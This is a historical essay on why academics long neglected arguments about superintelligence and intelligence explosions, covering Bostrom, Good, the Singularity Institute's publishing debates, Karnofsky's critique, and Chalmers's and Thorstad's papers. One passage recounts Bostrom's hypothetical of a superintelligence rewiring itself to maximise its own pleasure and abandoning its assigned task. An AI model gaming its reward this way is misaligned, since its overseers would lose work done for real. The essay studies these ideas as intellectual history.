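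*Review of Contemporary Philosophy* reprinted the paper in 2006, and Bostrom lists that version among his journal articles. The reprint is weak evidence that philosophers had become interested, because around that time this journal and two others, *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* and *Analysis and Metaphysics*, reprinted many of his older pieces, including a short story about ageing and the transhumanist FAQ. Stronger evidence is that *Minds and Machines*, an established journal on the philosophy of AI, published "The Superintelligent Will" in 2012. In that paper Bostrom developed the argument about goals at length, as a question about rationality.

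### Limits of the comparison

Philosophy journals were willing to print work on extinction when it was presented as a puzzle about probability or value. None of the papers Bostrom published in those journals before 2006 is mainly about superintelligence. He wrote about both subjects, so a lack of philosophical training cannot explain the difference.

But his papers differed in more than subject. "Existential Risks" and the simulation paper are the most similar pair, because Bostrom dates the first version of each to 2001 and both discuss extinction. The simulation paper argues for one surprising conclusion in thirteen pages. "Existential Risks" is a thirty-page survey that classifies many possible disasters and recommends policies, and philosophy journals seldom print papers like that on any subject. Its form could have kept it out of those journals even if editors had been interested in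 extinction.

The probability papers also benefited from years of work. Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on the same problems, and Robert Nozick, one of the best-known philosophers in America, selected it for Routledge's series of outstanding dissertations. Routledge published it as *Anthropic Bias* in 2002.

Hanson's work was divided similarly, though less of it was about extinction. In 1995, the academic journal *Social Epistemology* published his proposal for betting on scientific questions. His paper on explosive growth appeared in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and the Vinge symposium he organised appeared in *Extropy Online*. These examples don't show where he first tried to publish the paper or the symposium.

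Bostrom's publication list shows that *Mind* accepted a paper on the doomsday argument, but not whether he ever sent the journal one on superintelligence. Rejections would be better evidence than acceptances, but journals rarely disclose them and authors do not put them on their CVs.

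## Why did philosophers and AI researchers leave the subject alone?

Documents from the time support two explanations well. Philosophers were busy with a different question about machines, and AI researchers had largely turned from general intelligence to specialised programs. The subject was also speculative and fell between disciplines, which probably added to the neglect. There is less evidence that academics had read the arguments and found them weak, or that transhumanism put them off, and almost none that they found the topic too depressing. Nobody has tested the simplest possibility, that journals hardly ever received a paper on the subject.

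### What philosophers were asking instead

The obvious subject for a philosopher writing about artificial intelligence in the 1990s was whether a computer could think or understand. Philosophers were still replying to Searle, Dreyfus and Penrose on that question. It was also part of a much older debate about how the mind is related to the body, so nobody had to explain why it counted as philosophy.

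In "Predictions from Philosophy?", an essay first dated 1997, Bostrom tried to interest philosophers in forecasting. He thought the world needed polymaths who knew enough of several sciences to work on problems that specialists ignored or left to politicians and the press. He thought philosophers would suit the job because many sciences had begun as branches of philosophy, philosophers were trained to analyse arguments and clarify concepts, and some of their traditional problems had turned out to affect predictions. For example, if most people believed that computers could never be conscious, they would be less willing to let computers gradually replace them.

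Bostrom wrote that no one had yet founded a "philosophy of superintelligence", and he listed more than twenty questions for it. He asked how much more a human-like mind could predict if it ran a million times faster. He also asked whether programmers could make a superintelligence philanthropic or whether fixed rules would conflict with flexible thinking, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another.

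He worked through one example to show what a philosopher might contribute:

1. Imagine a superintelligence that understands its own machinery and can alter it.
2. Its makers motivate it with pleasure, which it will feel when it has solved a problem in physics.
3. It sees that it could rewire itself to feel as much pleasure as possible, for as long as it liked.
4. It does so and loses all interest in physics.

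Bostrom concluded that the makers would have to give the machine a goal outside itself, such as actually solving the problem. The machine would then have no reason to rewire itself, because neither pleasure nor a false belief that it had succeeded would solve the problem.

He expected some readers to dismiss the subject as "pure speculation" and leave it to science-fiction writers. He replied that the claim that we can know nothing about such matters is itself philosophical and needs an argument. He saw no reason to think the subject less academically respectable than aesthetics.

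The essay's reference list suggests a more practical obstacle. A philosopher could join the doomsday debate by answering an article in *Mind*, but there was no such article to answer on superintelligence. For the doomsday argument, Bostrom cited articles in *Nature*, *Mind* and *Philosophical Quarterly*, two of them Leslie's answers to critics. For the forecast of superintelligence, he cited several books, Minsky's magazine article, Moravec's paper in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and a work by de Garis for which the entry gives only a surname, an initial and a year.

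When Searle, a leading philosopher, did discuss the forecasts, he raised questions about personal identity, a subject philosophers had already written about at length. In 1999 he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil predicted that people would move their minds onto better hardware. Searle asked which would be the real person if the old body stayed alive, and who would vote, own the house or be married to the spouse if somebody made a million copies.

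This explanation fits Bostrom's publication record, since philosophy journals accepted his work on extinction when he connected it to a problem philosophers already discussed. It doesn't explain why nobody widened the debate sooner. Chalmers did so in 2010, when he was famous enough to choose his own subjects, but most of his arguments were available in 1998.

### AI after its winters

AI researchers had made bold promises that later hurt their field. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing official report in 1973, and most public funding for AI there soon disappeared. In the 1980s, American companies rushed into *expert systems*, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Attendance at AI conferences soared, then fell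 sharply when the boom ended. Researchers call such a collapse of funding and interest an *AI winter*.

By the mid-1990s some senior researchers were complaining that the field had lost its ambition. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize* (*AI Magazine*), wrote that AI had set out to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, but had shifted its emphasis to "performance programs", which were highly competent in a narrow area. He claimed that researchers were about to return to the original goal and would use the specialised programs as tools.

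John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, discussed the problem in the abstract of *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, a lecture apparently from 1998. He wrote that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many people to redefine AI so that humans would always do part of the work, which sometimes ruled out human-level AI altogether. He thought this redefinition held back students in particular.

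McCarthy and Nilsson both confirm that many of their colleagues had lowered their aims. Neither says that fear of another AI winter was the reason, although McCarthy's remark about exploiting discoveries suggests commercial pressure. McCarthy had worked in AI since the 1950s and Nilsson since the early 1960s, and they had little to lose by talking about human-level machines. Junior researchers applying for grants might have been more careful, but this is a guess, since they left no statements.

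Even the ambitious researchers were mainly asking how to reach human-level AI. In *AI Rising*, a talk apparently given in autumn 1999, Nilsson asked whether the lessons of AI's first fifty years were enough to produce it in the next fifty. Good had asked what would happen after that, but researchers who were unsure of reaching human level had an obvious reason to put off his question.

The AI winters best explain why AI researchers in the 1990s wrote so little about very capable machines, even in places where they could publish almost anything else about AI. But the winters can't be the whole explanation. Good's article attracted little notice in 1965, when AI researchers were at their most optimistic, and philosophers neglected the subject too, though they did not depend on AI funding.

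Edge's *Communal Intelligence* attributes a different explanation to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On this view, ordinary digital computers improved so quickly that no other kind of machine seemed worth building, and people "just rather stopped worrying" about intelligent machines for a while. The recollection is second-hand, and it doesn't account for Moravec and Bostrom, who expected superhuman machines because ordinary computers were improving so fast.

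### The Stanford symposium

Hofstadter organised a public symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", in response to recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec. The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The announcement invited people to take the date, April Fools' Day, "as you will". It cited prominent and often favourable reviews in the national press as evidence that the books were "not the works of crackpots", but didn't mention any academic response to them.

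Stanford's departments of philosophy and computer science were among the sponsors, so neither thought the subject too disreputable to support. But the announced speakers did not include a philosopher. Besides Kurzweil and Moravec, they were:

- Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had just warned in *Wired* magazine about the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology
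- John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection
- John Koza, who had developed a related method called genetic programming
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher
- Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who searched for extraterrestrial intelligence
- Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*

Three days later Mike Linksvayer pointed out on the Extropians list that Hofstadter hadn't invited anyone who believed intelligence requires a biological brain. That kept the panel on what would happen if such machines arrived. It also excluded the position for which Searle, who taught nearby at Berkeley, was best known, and the dispute about machines that philosophers knew best.

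According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, the speakers disagreed about when intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous self-replicating ones would be, but none seemed to doubt that intelligent machines would arrive eventually. Koza thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take much more computing power.

Moravec's talk, preserved in the transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, gives some idea of the level of the discussion. He first answered Joy by saying that dynamite had long been widely available and that society had developed defences against people who misused it, much as animals had evolved immune systems. If somebody released an engineered disease, he argued, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had worked on making it. He put the chance of halting the new technologies at "essentially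 zero", because any company that automated a little better would grow at the expense of its rivals.

Moravec then spent most of his time on factory vehicles and a robot vacuum cleaner that he hoped to see before 2010. He thought a robot with a thousand MIPS of computing power would be about as clever as a guppy. He expected four generations of household robots over the next thirty or forty years, starting at the level of a lizard and ending with machines that could reason. He described the engineering in detail, but had spent only a few minutes on human survival, which he discussed through analogies.

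Hofstadter was disappointed with the speakers. Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010), a blog sympathetic to their ideas, quotes his complaint that they "didn't confront their own ideas". He felt they were calling for everything to go faster without asking where they were going. In another interview he said that the books by Kurzweil and Moravec mixed solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that they were hard to separate, and that he found the two men's world unsavoury in many ways. He had joined it anyway, because they were clever and he found their claims confusing.

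Hofstadter was also concerned that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor looked for serious arguments against them, according to *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blog post about a later talk. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an audience member's account of another Stanford meeting in May 2006, reports that he called for much more rigorous discussion. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, spoke at the same meeting. He described the robot car that his team had used to win a race and said little about the singularity.

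The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the symposium of 2000 the best debate on machine intelligence "seen in academia in years". Foresight was not neutral, since it regarded Merkle as one of its own, but its praise implies that universities had held few such debates. Stanford had already discussed machine intelligence in a narrower form. In November 1997, according to Stanford University, Hofstadter's largest symposium there that autumn was about musical composition and centred on two existing programs, one of which imitated composers' styles. Musicologists and computer scientists could listen to the results and argue about them, but nobody could examine a superintelligence in this way.

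### Speculation, breadth and gloom

In 2002, Bostrom suggested that existential risk had been neglected partly because many of the gravest risks came from technologies people had only recently begun to understand. He added that the subject was unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative, and that people disliked thinking seriously about something so depressing.

Academics neglected the subject partly because the technologies were new. Few people had heard of nanotechnology before the mid-1980s, for example. But academics had more than thirty years to respond to Good's argument about intelligent machines.

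Gloom is the least convincing of the three explanations. Scientists wrote about nuclear winter in *Science*, and philosophers discussed Parfit's war that kills everyone. Many people who wrote about superintelligence were also optimistic about it, and journals published their hopes no more often than their fears. Bostrom also thought that people find it hard to take existential disasters seriously because nobody has ever seen one. That may be true of the public, but scientists wrote about nuclear winter even though nobody had seen one.

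The breadth of the subject made it hard to study and to review. In "Predictions from Philosophy?", Bostrom warned that a philosopher writing on Hanson's Great Filter would have to learn a great deal of evolutionary biology before having an informed opinion. An editor who received the paper would need a referee who knew both subjects. Hanson had trouble finding such people even for the *Journal of Transhumanism*, whose readers were unusually keen to help. Researchers also had no standard method to learn from colleagues, as a biologist studying dung beetles would. Moravec and Sandberg, for example, disagreed on how to scale up from the retina to the brain.

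In 2010, Chalmers suggested that academics resisted the singularity idea perhaps mainly because of its "highly speculative flavour". He offered no evidence for this, and journals did publish very speculative work. For example, Bostrom's paper on living in a computer simulation is at least as strange as a forecast of intelligent machines.

A referee could check the reasoning in the simulation paper without knowing which of its three claims was true, but a forecast of superintelligence depended on several uncertain estimates, and a referee who doubted any of them could reject it. Chalmers tried to solve this problem by setting out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published his 59-page paper, which suggests that this worked, though his reputation must have helped.

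### Whether the arguments deserved to be ignored

A sceptic would say that academics ignored the subject because there was little in it worth reading. Wilks (2019), a veteran AI researcher, made a version of this argument to a London audience. He welcomed philosophers who examined how AI worked, and thought that Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett had helped the field a great deal by questioning its methods. He objected that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without examining its methods, goals and successes in detail. He contrasted Bostrom with Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built the early chatbot ELIZA before warning people about it.

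The writing of the 1990s gives this view some support. Bostrom called his discussion of the machine that rewires itself "naive, oversimplified and very preliminary". He cited two projects as evidence that the pursuit of superintelligence was "getting really hot". One was a Japanese plan to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, and the other was Cog, an American robot that might soon mimic a two-year-old's behaviour apart from language. Neither project came close to its goal. Good's guess of 1978 and Simon's prediction of twenty years had also failed, so an academic who knew this history had grounds to doubt the next date.

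Many academics also knew from experience how limited computers were. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter recalled programming machines so rigid that the slightest typing error ruined a program. The goal of making them flexible had seemed "infinitely far away".

But doubts about the dates are not a good reason to ignore the subject. Chalmers shared those doubts. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He still considered it more likely than not before 2100, and thought the consequences would be so great that even a small chance deserved study. Wilks's standard is also hard to apply to machines nobody has built. Weizenbaum could safely build ELIZA before worrying about it, but if Good and Vinge were right, people might not be able to correct a mistake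 in the first superintelligent machine.

In the 1940s, some physicists wondered whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they took the possibility seriously enough to do the calculations. The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers (2006), in *What about the Singularity?*, wrote that by 2050 people might laugh at fears about superintelligent machines as they now laugh at the fear about the bomb, then added, "But perhaps not." Bostrom, by contrast, considered ignition to have been a real risk, even though it turned out to be physically impossible, because nobody could rule it out at the time.

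Most academics had probably never considered Good's argument about superintelligence. If AI researchers and philosophers had weighed such arguments and rejected them, some would probably have published their reasons, as Korb and Oliver did in *Mind* when they rejected the doomsday argument. No leading journal published a comparable refutation of Good's argument before 2000.

Clear dismissals by AI researchers came later, after Bostrom's 2014 book had made the subject famous. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, found that many prominent researchers thought his basic views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. Oren Etzioni, who headed an AI institute in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", a phrase of Asimov's. He had co-written the 1994 paper on preventing softbots from doing harm, so he was not indifferent to safety. These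 opinions came from researchers who had already heard the argument, so they can't explain why their predecessors were silent twenty years earlier.

### Transhumanism and cryonics

The people who wrote about superintelligence often wrote about less respectable subjects as well. Bostrom's "Predictions from Philosophy?" opens with a proposal to academic philosophers and ends by promoting transhumanism. He told readers that the best thing they could do for the world might be to make their work relevant to transhumanist goals, and that the World Transhumanist Association existed to help them. He also mentioned that nanotechnology might revive people in cryonic storage, and a philosopher curious about intelligent machines could easily have stopped reading at that point.

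There is little sign that anyone left the subject alone. Bostrom's acknowledgments include Parfit, Leslie and several philosophers of science, among them Nancy Cartwright and Colin Howson of the London School of Economics. They had discussed or commented on at least some of his ideas, though he doesn't say which. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's doctoral advisers were baffled by his thesis and rarely agreed with his conclusions, but they respected him and mostly didn't interfere. Later, philosophy journals accepted his papers even when he wrote openly as a transhumanist.

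The dates also don't fit this explanation well. Academics had overlooked Good's paper for more than twenty years before there were any Extropians, and most philosophers in the 1990s had probably never heard of the group. The association with Extropians may have mattered more once the ideas reached a wider public. By 2015 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had told Khatchadourian that the whole debate was "really about religion".

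### How many papers journals received

Editors may have received very few papers on superintelligence, though most of these explanations assume they had some to turn down. Only a handful of people were writing seriously about the subject in the late 1990s, and most of them had easier ways to reach readers. Moravec had his book publishers, and Yudkowsky had his website and no academic career to advance. Kuipers, a well-established professor who thought a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity, even by accident, also put his thoughts on the web, in a short note.

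Bostrom was the most likely person to have submitted such papers, since he was already writing for philosophy journals. But Khatchadourian reports that he had little interest in conventional philosophy, partly because he expected superintelligent minds to make it obsolete. He compared it to digging a tunnel with a small shovel when a giant bulldozer was due the next day. It would have made sense for him to send journals the philosophy that would earn him a post, and to publish his work on superintelligence wherever it would appear soonest.

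Even complete records of submissions would be hard to interpret. Few submissions could mean that writers didn't care about journals, or that they correctly expected rejection and didn't send their papers. Their letters and emails would help show which. Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg could also say which papers they sent to journals and what the editors told them.

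## Did publishing outside the mainstream cost the ideas credibility?

Publishing outside the mainstream hurt the Singularity Institute's credibility with academics and donors. But the critics who wrote at length mostly objected to the arguments, and they kept objecting after a philosophy journal and Oxford University Press had published the work. Several leading AI researchers changed their minds only in the 2020s, after seeing what new AI systems could do.

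Early reactions are scarce. The five people who commented on Bostrom's article in *Futures* in 2003 discussed his forecast and how much it mattered, not where he had published before. By 2010 ridicule seems to have been common. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities, thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame many people "laugh off" discussion of them. It still did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong choice for donors.

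### The institute's missing papers

Luke Muehlhauser, a supporter who had recently quit an IT job to write about AI, tried to persuade the institute (SIAI) to change how it published. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser (2011) pointed out that SIAI had nothing in established peer-reviewed journals, unlike almost every other research institute that had existed for ten years. He had read most of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. He thought researchers in the field still hadn't caught up with Yudkowsky's ideas from about 2001, partly because nobody had presented those ideas in their language or their journals.

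He expected journal articles to make donors take the institute more seriously, make it look less like a cult, and reduce the time its staff spent answering the same basic questions. He also thought that able researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky might start to help, and that others would offer criticism, some of it useful.

Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" to show how much rewriting journal publication would take. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In his example, a person who wants a diamond must choose between two boxes and guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky introduced the term "volition" for the sense in which the person really wants box B. Philosophers already had a large literature on what people would want if they were fully informed, and Muehlhauser thought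 a journal would expect an author to use it.

He also noticed that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for correcting a person's mistake about how to get the diamond and for changing what the person ultimately wants, for example by imagining that people had "grown up farther together". Philosophers distinguish the two because the second raises much harder questions about whose wishes the machine is following. Unlike his first complaint, which was about vocabulary, this one concerns the proposal itself, and a philosophy referee would probably have raised it in 2004.

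The next month Muehlhauser moved from Los Angeles to the San Francisco Bay Area and began making the opposite case. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, gave four reasons:

- Articles on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to get more attention than articles in journals.
- Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise to write.
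- Journals dislike novelty, and reviewers can be biased.
- It is easier to work with established academics and influence them, as Carl Shulman, one of the institute's researchers, was doing.

Readers disputed most of this in the comments. One answered the first reason by pointing to Google Scholar, where Yudkowsky's two chapters in an academic book co-edited by Bostrom already had more citations than his much older web tutorial on Bayes's theorem. Another defended peer review, saying that it nearly always improves a paper and stops authors from misrepresenting earlier work, so readers who don't know a subject well can use it as a rough guide to how seriously to take a claim.

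A third reader brought up Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous math problem, on a preprint server and did not send it to a journal. Others replied that he was a rare exception, and one wondered whether anybody would have noticed the proof if he hadn't already been known. Mathematicians could also check his proof line by line, which nobody could do with a forecast of superintelligence.

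The institute's work reached some academics without being published in journals. One commenter had just read a doctoral thesis from Rutgers University, which has one of the most highly ranked philosophy departments. Its author named John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as inspirations. Russell and Norvig also discussed Yudkowsky's ideas in the third edition of their AI textbook.

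But most academics were not impressed. In November 2011 Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director and invited questions from members of LessWrong, a discussion website that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays on rational thinking. A user named quartz (2011) asked what he would do about the institute's reputation for lacking rigour, and claimed that "essentially no academics" believed its research was high-quality. Yudkowsky had recently claimed that building a safe machine would mostly require a rigorous understanding of general intelligence. If so, quartz argued, researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work on it, and they were not doing so.

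In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2011) said that a journal would delay a paper by four months to two years, and that authors spent dozens of hours adjusting sentences after the important part was done. He preferred the approach of the mathematician Tim Gowers, who in 2009 invited readers of his blog to help with an unsolved problem. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had solved the problem and a harder one that included it. Muehlhauser thought the Singularity Institute had made progress on decision theory in the same way, though not quite as fast.

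The comparison is weak because Gowers and one of the people who joined him had won the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, so they didn't need a journal to get other mathematicians' attention. Muehlhauser also estimated that the institute had enough finished ideas for 30 to 40 papers but nobody to write them. Academics could hardly judge research that existed only in emails, blog posts and conversations.

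By the middle of 2012 Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either of his earlier posts. He said that nearly all the institute's research still happened in conversation, but that writing papers forced authors to be clearer and helped reach busy scientists, who often used peer review to decide what to read. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter in an academic collection from Springer, shows the change. It drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. It recommended "ideal preference theories", which are about what people would want under better conditions, and so put Yudkowsky's idea in terms philosophers would recognise.

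### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, published the most detailed criticism of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong in May 2012 (Karnofsky, 2012). He wrote that he had read a very large proportion of its public arguments. He mentioned its low output of publications in a single sentence, but he was much more concerned that its main argument seemed wrong, and he raised three objections.

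1. The institute wanted to build a superintelligent machine with goals that it had proved to be safe. Karnofsky thought the proof could be mistaken, the definition of safety could be wrong, or the machine could misunderstand the world. Nobody would be able to test the theory first. Even if 100 of the world's most suitable people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%.
2. The institute assumed that a very intelligent machine would be an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought it could be a *tool*. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. A superintelligent tool would be safer, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent.
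3. The institute's plan made sense only if machines jumped suddenly to general intelligence. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless.

Karnofsky admitted that he had not made a tight case against the institute, and said its arguments were "too vague" for anyone to make one. This was partly because its staff had spread their arguments over hundreds of posts, and no editor had made them state which assumptions they were prepared to defend.

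He also looked for independent endorsements of the institute, and wrote that it should have won more impressive ones if it had argued such important claims well. Two famous supporters, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, seemed from their talks to disagree with its views on safety. Successful products, major awards or clear innovations would have reassured him, but he found none that were good enough. He was also bothered that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. A few journal articles would have met some of these concerns, but they could not have shown him whether the institute was well run.

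In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its leaders had managed it badly in the past. He agreed that the Future of Humanity Institute had the peer-reviewed papers and Oxford's credibility, while his own institute did research that looked "weird" to the mainstream. The subject reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, and he admitted that his institute had a bad reputation with some people. He thought the two organisations complemented each other, because his could do unusual things that a university could not.

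He had better answers to the objections about AI. Agents would be more powerful than tools, so people would have strong incentives to build them. If the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent. He also denied that the case depended on a sudden jump:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
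2. They will not necessarily do what we want.
3. Research can make it more likely that they will.
4. The research may take a long time, so people should start now.

Muehlhauser added that the change could be fast even if machines did not improve themselves. If programmers worked out how to write a generally intelligent program long after there were enough fast computers to run it, they could go from one such program to billions as quickly as they could copy the software. He called this a *computing overhang*, and said it was one of many ideas the institute had lacked the resources to write up in detail.

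Karnofsky's exchange with the institute served much the same purpose as peer review. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and the institute sent him about 14,000. But he made this offer twelve years after Yudkowsky helped found the institute, and few outsiders would have been so patient.

Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had instead reasoned that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He had rejected this argument in 2012, and the institute's leaders did not use it either. By 2016 he had become much more worried about advanced AI. He explained that he had once assumed AI researchers had good reasons to be unconcerned and weren't bothering to reply to the institute. He dropped this assumption after getting to know the researchers better and seeing how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

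Karnofsky's change of mind is the clearest evidence that academic neglect harmed the ideas. He was an intelligent and unusually thorough outsider, and he took the experts' silence as a sign that they had considered the arguments and rejected them, when most had probably never read them.

### Chalmers's paper as a test

In 2010 Chalmers, a famous philosopher, published the argument in an academic journal. If the old outlets had been the main problem, critics should have treated the argument differently after that. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers wrote that earlier discussion had often taken place in non-academic forums and "in non-rigorous ways". He wanted to make the discussion more rigorous.

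Chalmers's paper began as a talk, which the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard at the City University of New York in 2009. Pigliucci wrote a scathing review, complaining that Chalmers had not defined human-level or greater-than-human AI and had given no positive reasons for his premises. Chalmers had also said that the premises would hold unless something prevented them, a condition Pigliucci thought protected them but made the argument almost empty. He also wrote that Chalmers read too much science fiction, and that talks like this gave philosophy a bad name.

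Pigliucci was mainly attacking the argument, but the remark about science fiction shows that the subject could embarrass even a leading philosopher speaking at a university. In the published paper, Chalmers dealt with most of the specific complaints. He defined three levels of AI and gave separate reasons for expecting people to reach each one. For human-level AI, he argued that engineers could copy the brain, or that artificial evolution could produce intelligence as natural evolution had. He also sorted the possible obstacles to progress into disasters, resource shortages, and a lack of interest in building better machines.

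At a party at the end of a consciousness conference in Tucson, Chalmers and the physicist Uziel Awret agreed to organise a symposium on the paper. Awret (2012) reports in *Introduction* that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* received enough commentaries to fill two special issues. They came from nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers and people in fields from psychiatry to cultural studies.

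By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 contributions endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, and eleven leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and seven wholeheartedly sceptical. Of the eight AI researchers, only Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott were among the sceptics.

This does not show what most philosophers and AI researchers thought, because Awret invited many of the contributors and others chose to take part. Several had been arguing about the subject for years, including Bostrom, Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick, who had commented on Vinge's singularity in 1998. But sceptics such as Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield also contributed, and earlier discussions had seldom drawn such well-known opponents.

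Chalmers thought setting out the argument in steps had only partly worked, because four of the seven wholehearted sceptics did not really address his reasons. Greenfield and two others said AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that if these things are essential, engineers can build them in.

Chalmers's exchange with McDermott went better. McDermott objected that intelligence might rise by smaller and smaller amounts and approach a limit, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by definition, since each new generation of machines in his argument had to be more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. McDermott could still deny that machines would keep improving by that much. The exchange showed where they disagreed and how much Chalmers was assuming about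 growth.

Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He thought humanity would become vastly more intelligent in any case, because average intelligence test scores were already rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing too. Chalmers calculated that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years, which would make people much cleverer than they are now, but not as far above us as we are above mice.

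McDermott and Dennett also thought people should spend their time on more urgent problems. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, and that millions could still think about the environment.

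The paper did change some minds. In a comment under his March 2011 post, Muehlhauser recalled that he had found the subject silly and too speculative when he had read only a little Kurzweil, but took it seriously after reading the arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers. Two of those three had published outside philosophy journals, so he was probably responding more to better arguments than to a better outlet.

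### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. In his review for *Futures*, Brundage wrote that people had mostly discussed the long-term risks of AI in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. He thought Bostrom's book was clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of them. In his view, it demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could safely ignore the risks for the time being.

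Brundage was less convinced that intelligence would increase very rapidly. Bostrom had expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom argued that a system might reach a crossover point, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself. Its growing intelligence would then increase the optimisation power, and progress could suddenly accelerate.

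Brundage reported three replies. Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single thing to improve, and that one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who had studied technological progress, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology improve faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, thought that AI progress might stall because problems become exponentially more complex. That could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Computers might then become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but no cleverer.

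Brundage also found the chapters on policy too abstract. Bostrom proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he said little about which technologies he meant or how society could do this.

These criticisms all concern Bostrom's argument and don't depend on his links with transhumanism or the obscure places where he had once published. An Oxford book was easier to take seriously than a web page, but this one also had famous admirers. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million went to a centre Bostrom directed. Their support brought the book publicity that few academic works receive. The book also attracted newspaper articles claiming to debunk fears of superintelligence by pointing out how limited existing machines were. Brundage thought these articles missed the point,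 since Bostrom had argued that safety work should start decades before superintelligent machines existed.

After the book came out, AI researchers such as Wilks and Etzioni dismissed the warnings despite its prestigious publisher. Others still wanted a more careful debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked in *Prospect* magazine why AI was not getting more philosophical scrutiny, six years after Chalmers had tried to interest philosophers in it.

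### Growth and values

Philosophers eventually examined the argument closely in a leading journal. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, David Thorstad argued that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom had not justified their assumptions about growth. An intelligence explosion requires machines to keep improving quickly through many generations, and Thorstad gave several reasons to doubt that they would.

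One of Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes at least eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that a machine could improve most of its parts and still be limited by the slowest one. He also noted that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. If each improvement in intelligence needs far more computing power than the last, faster computers alone will not cause an explosion.

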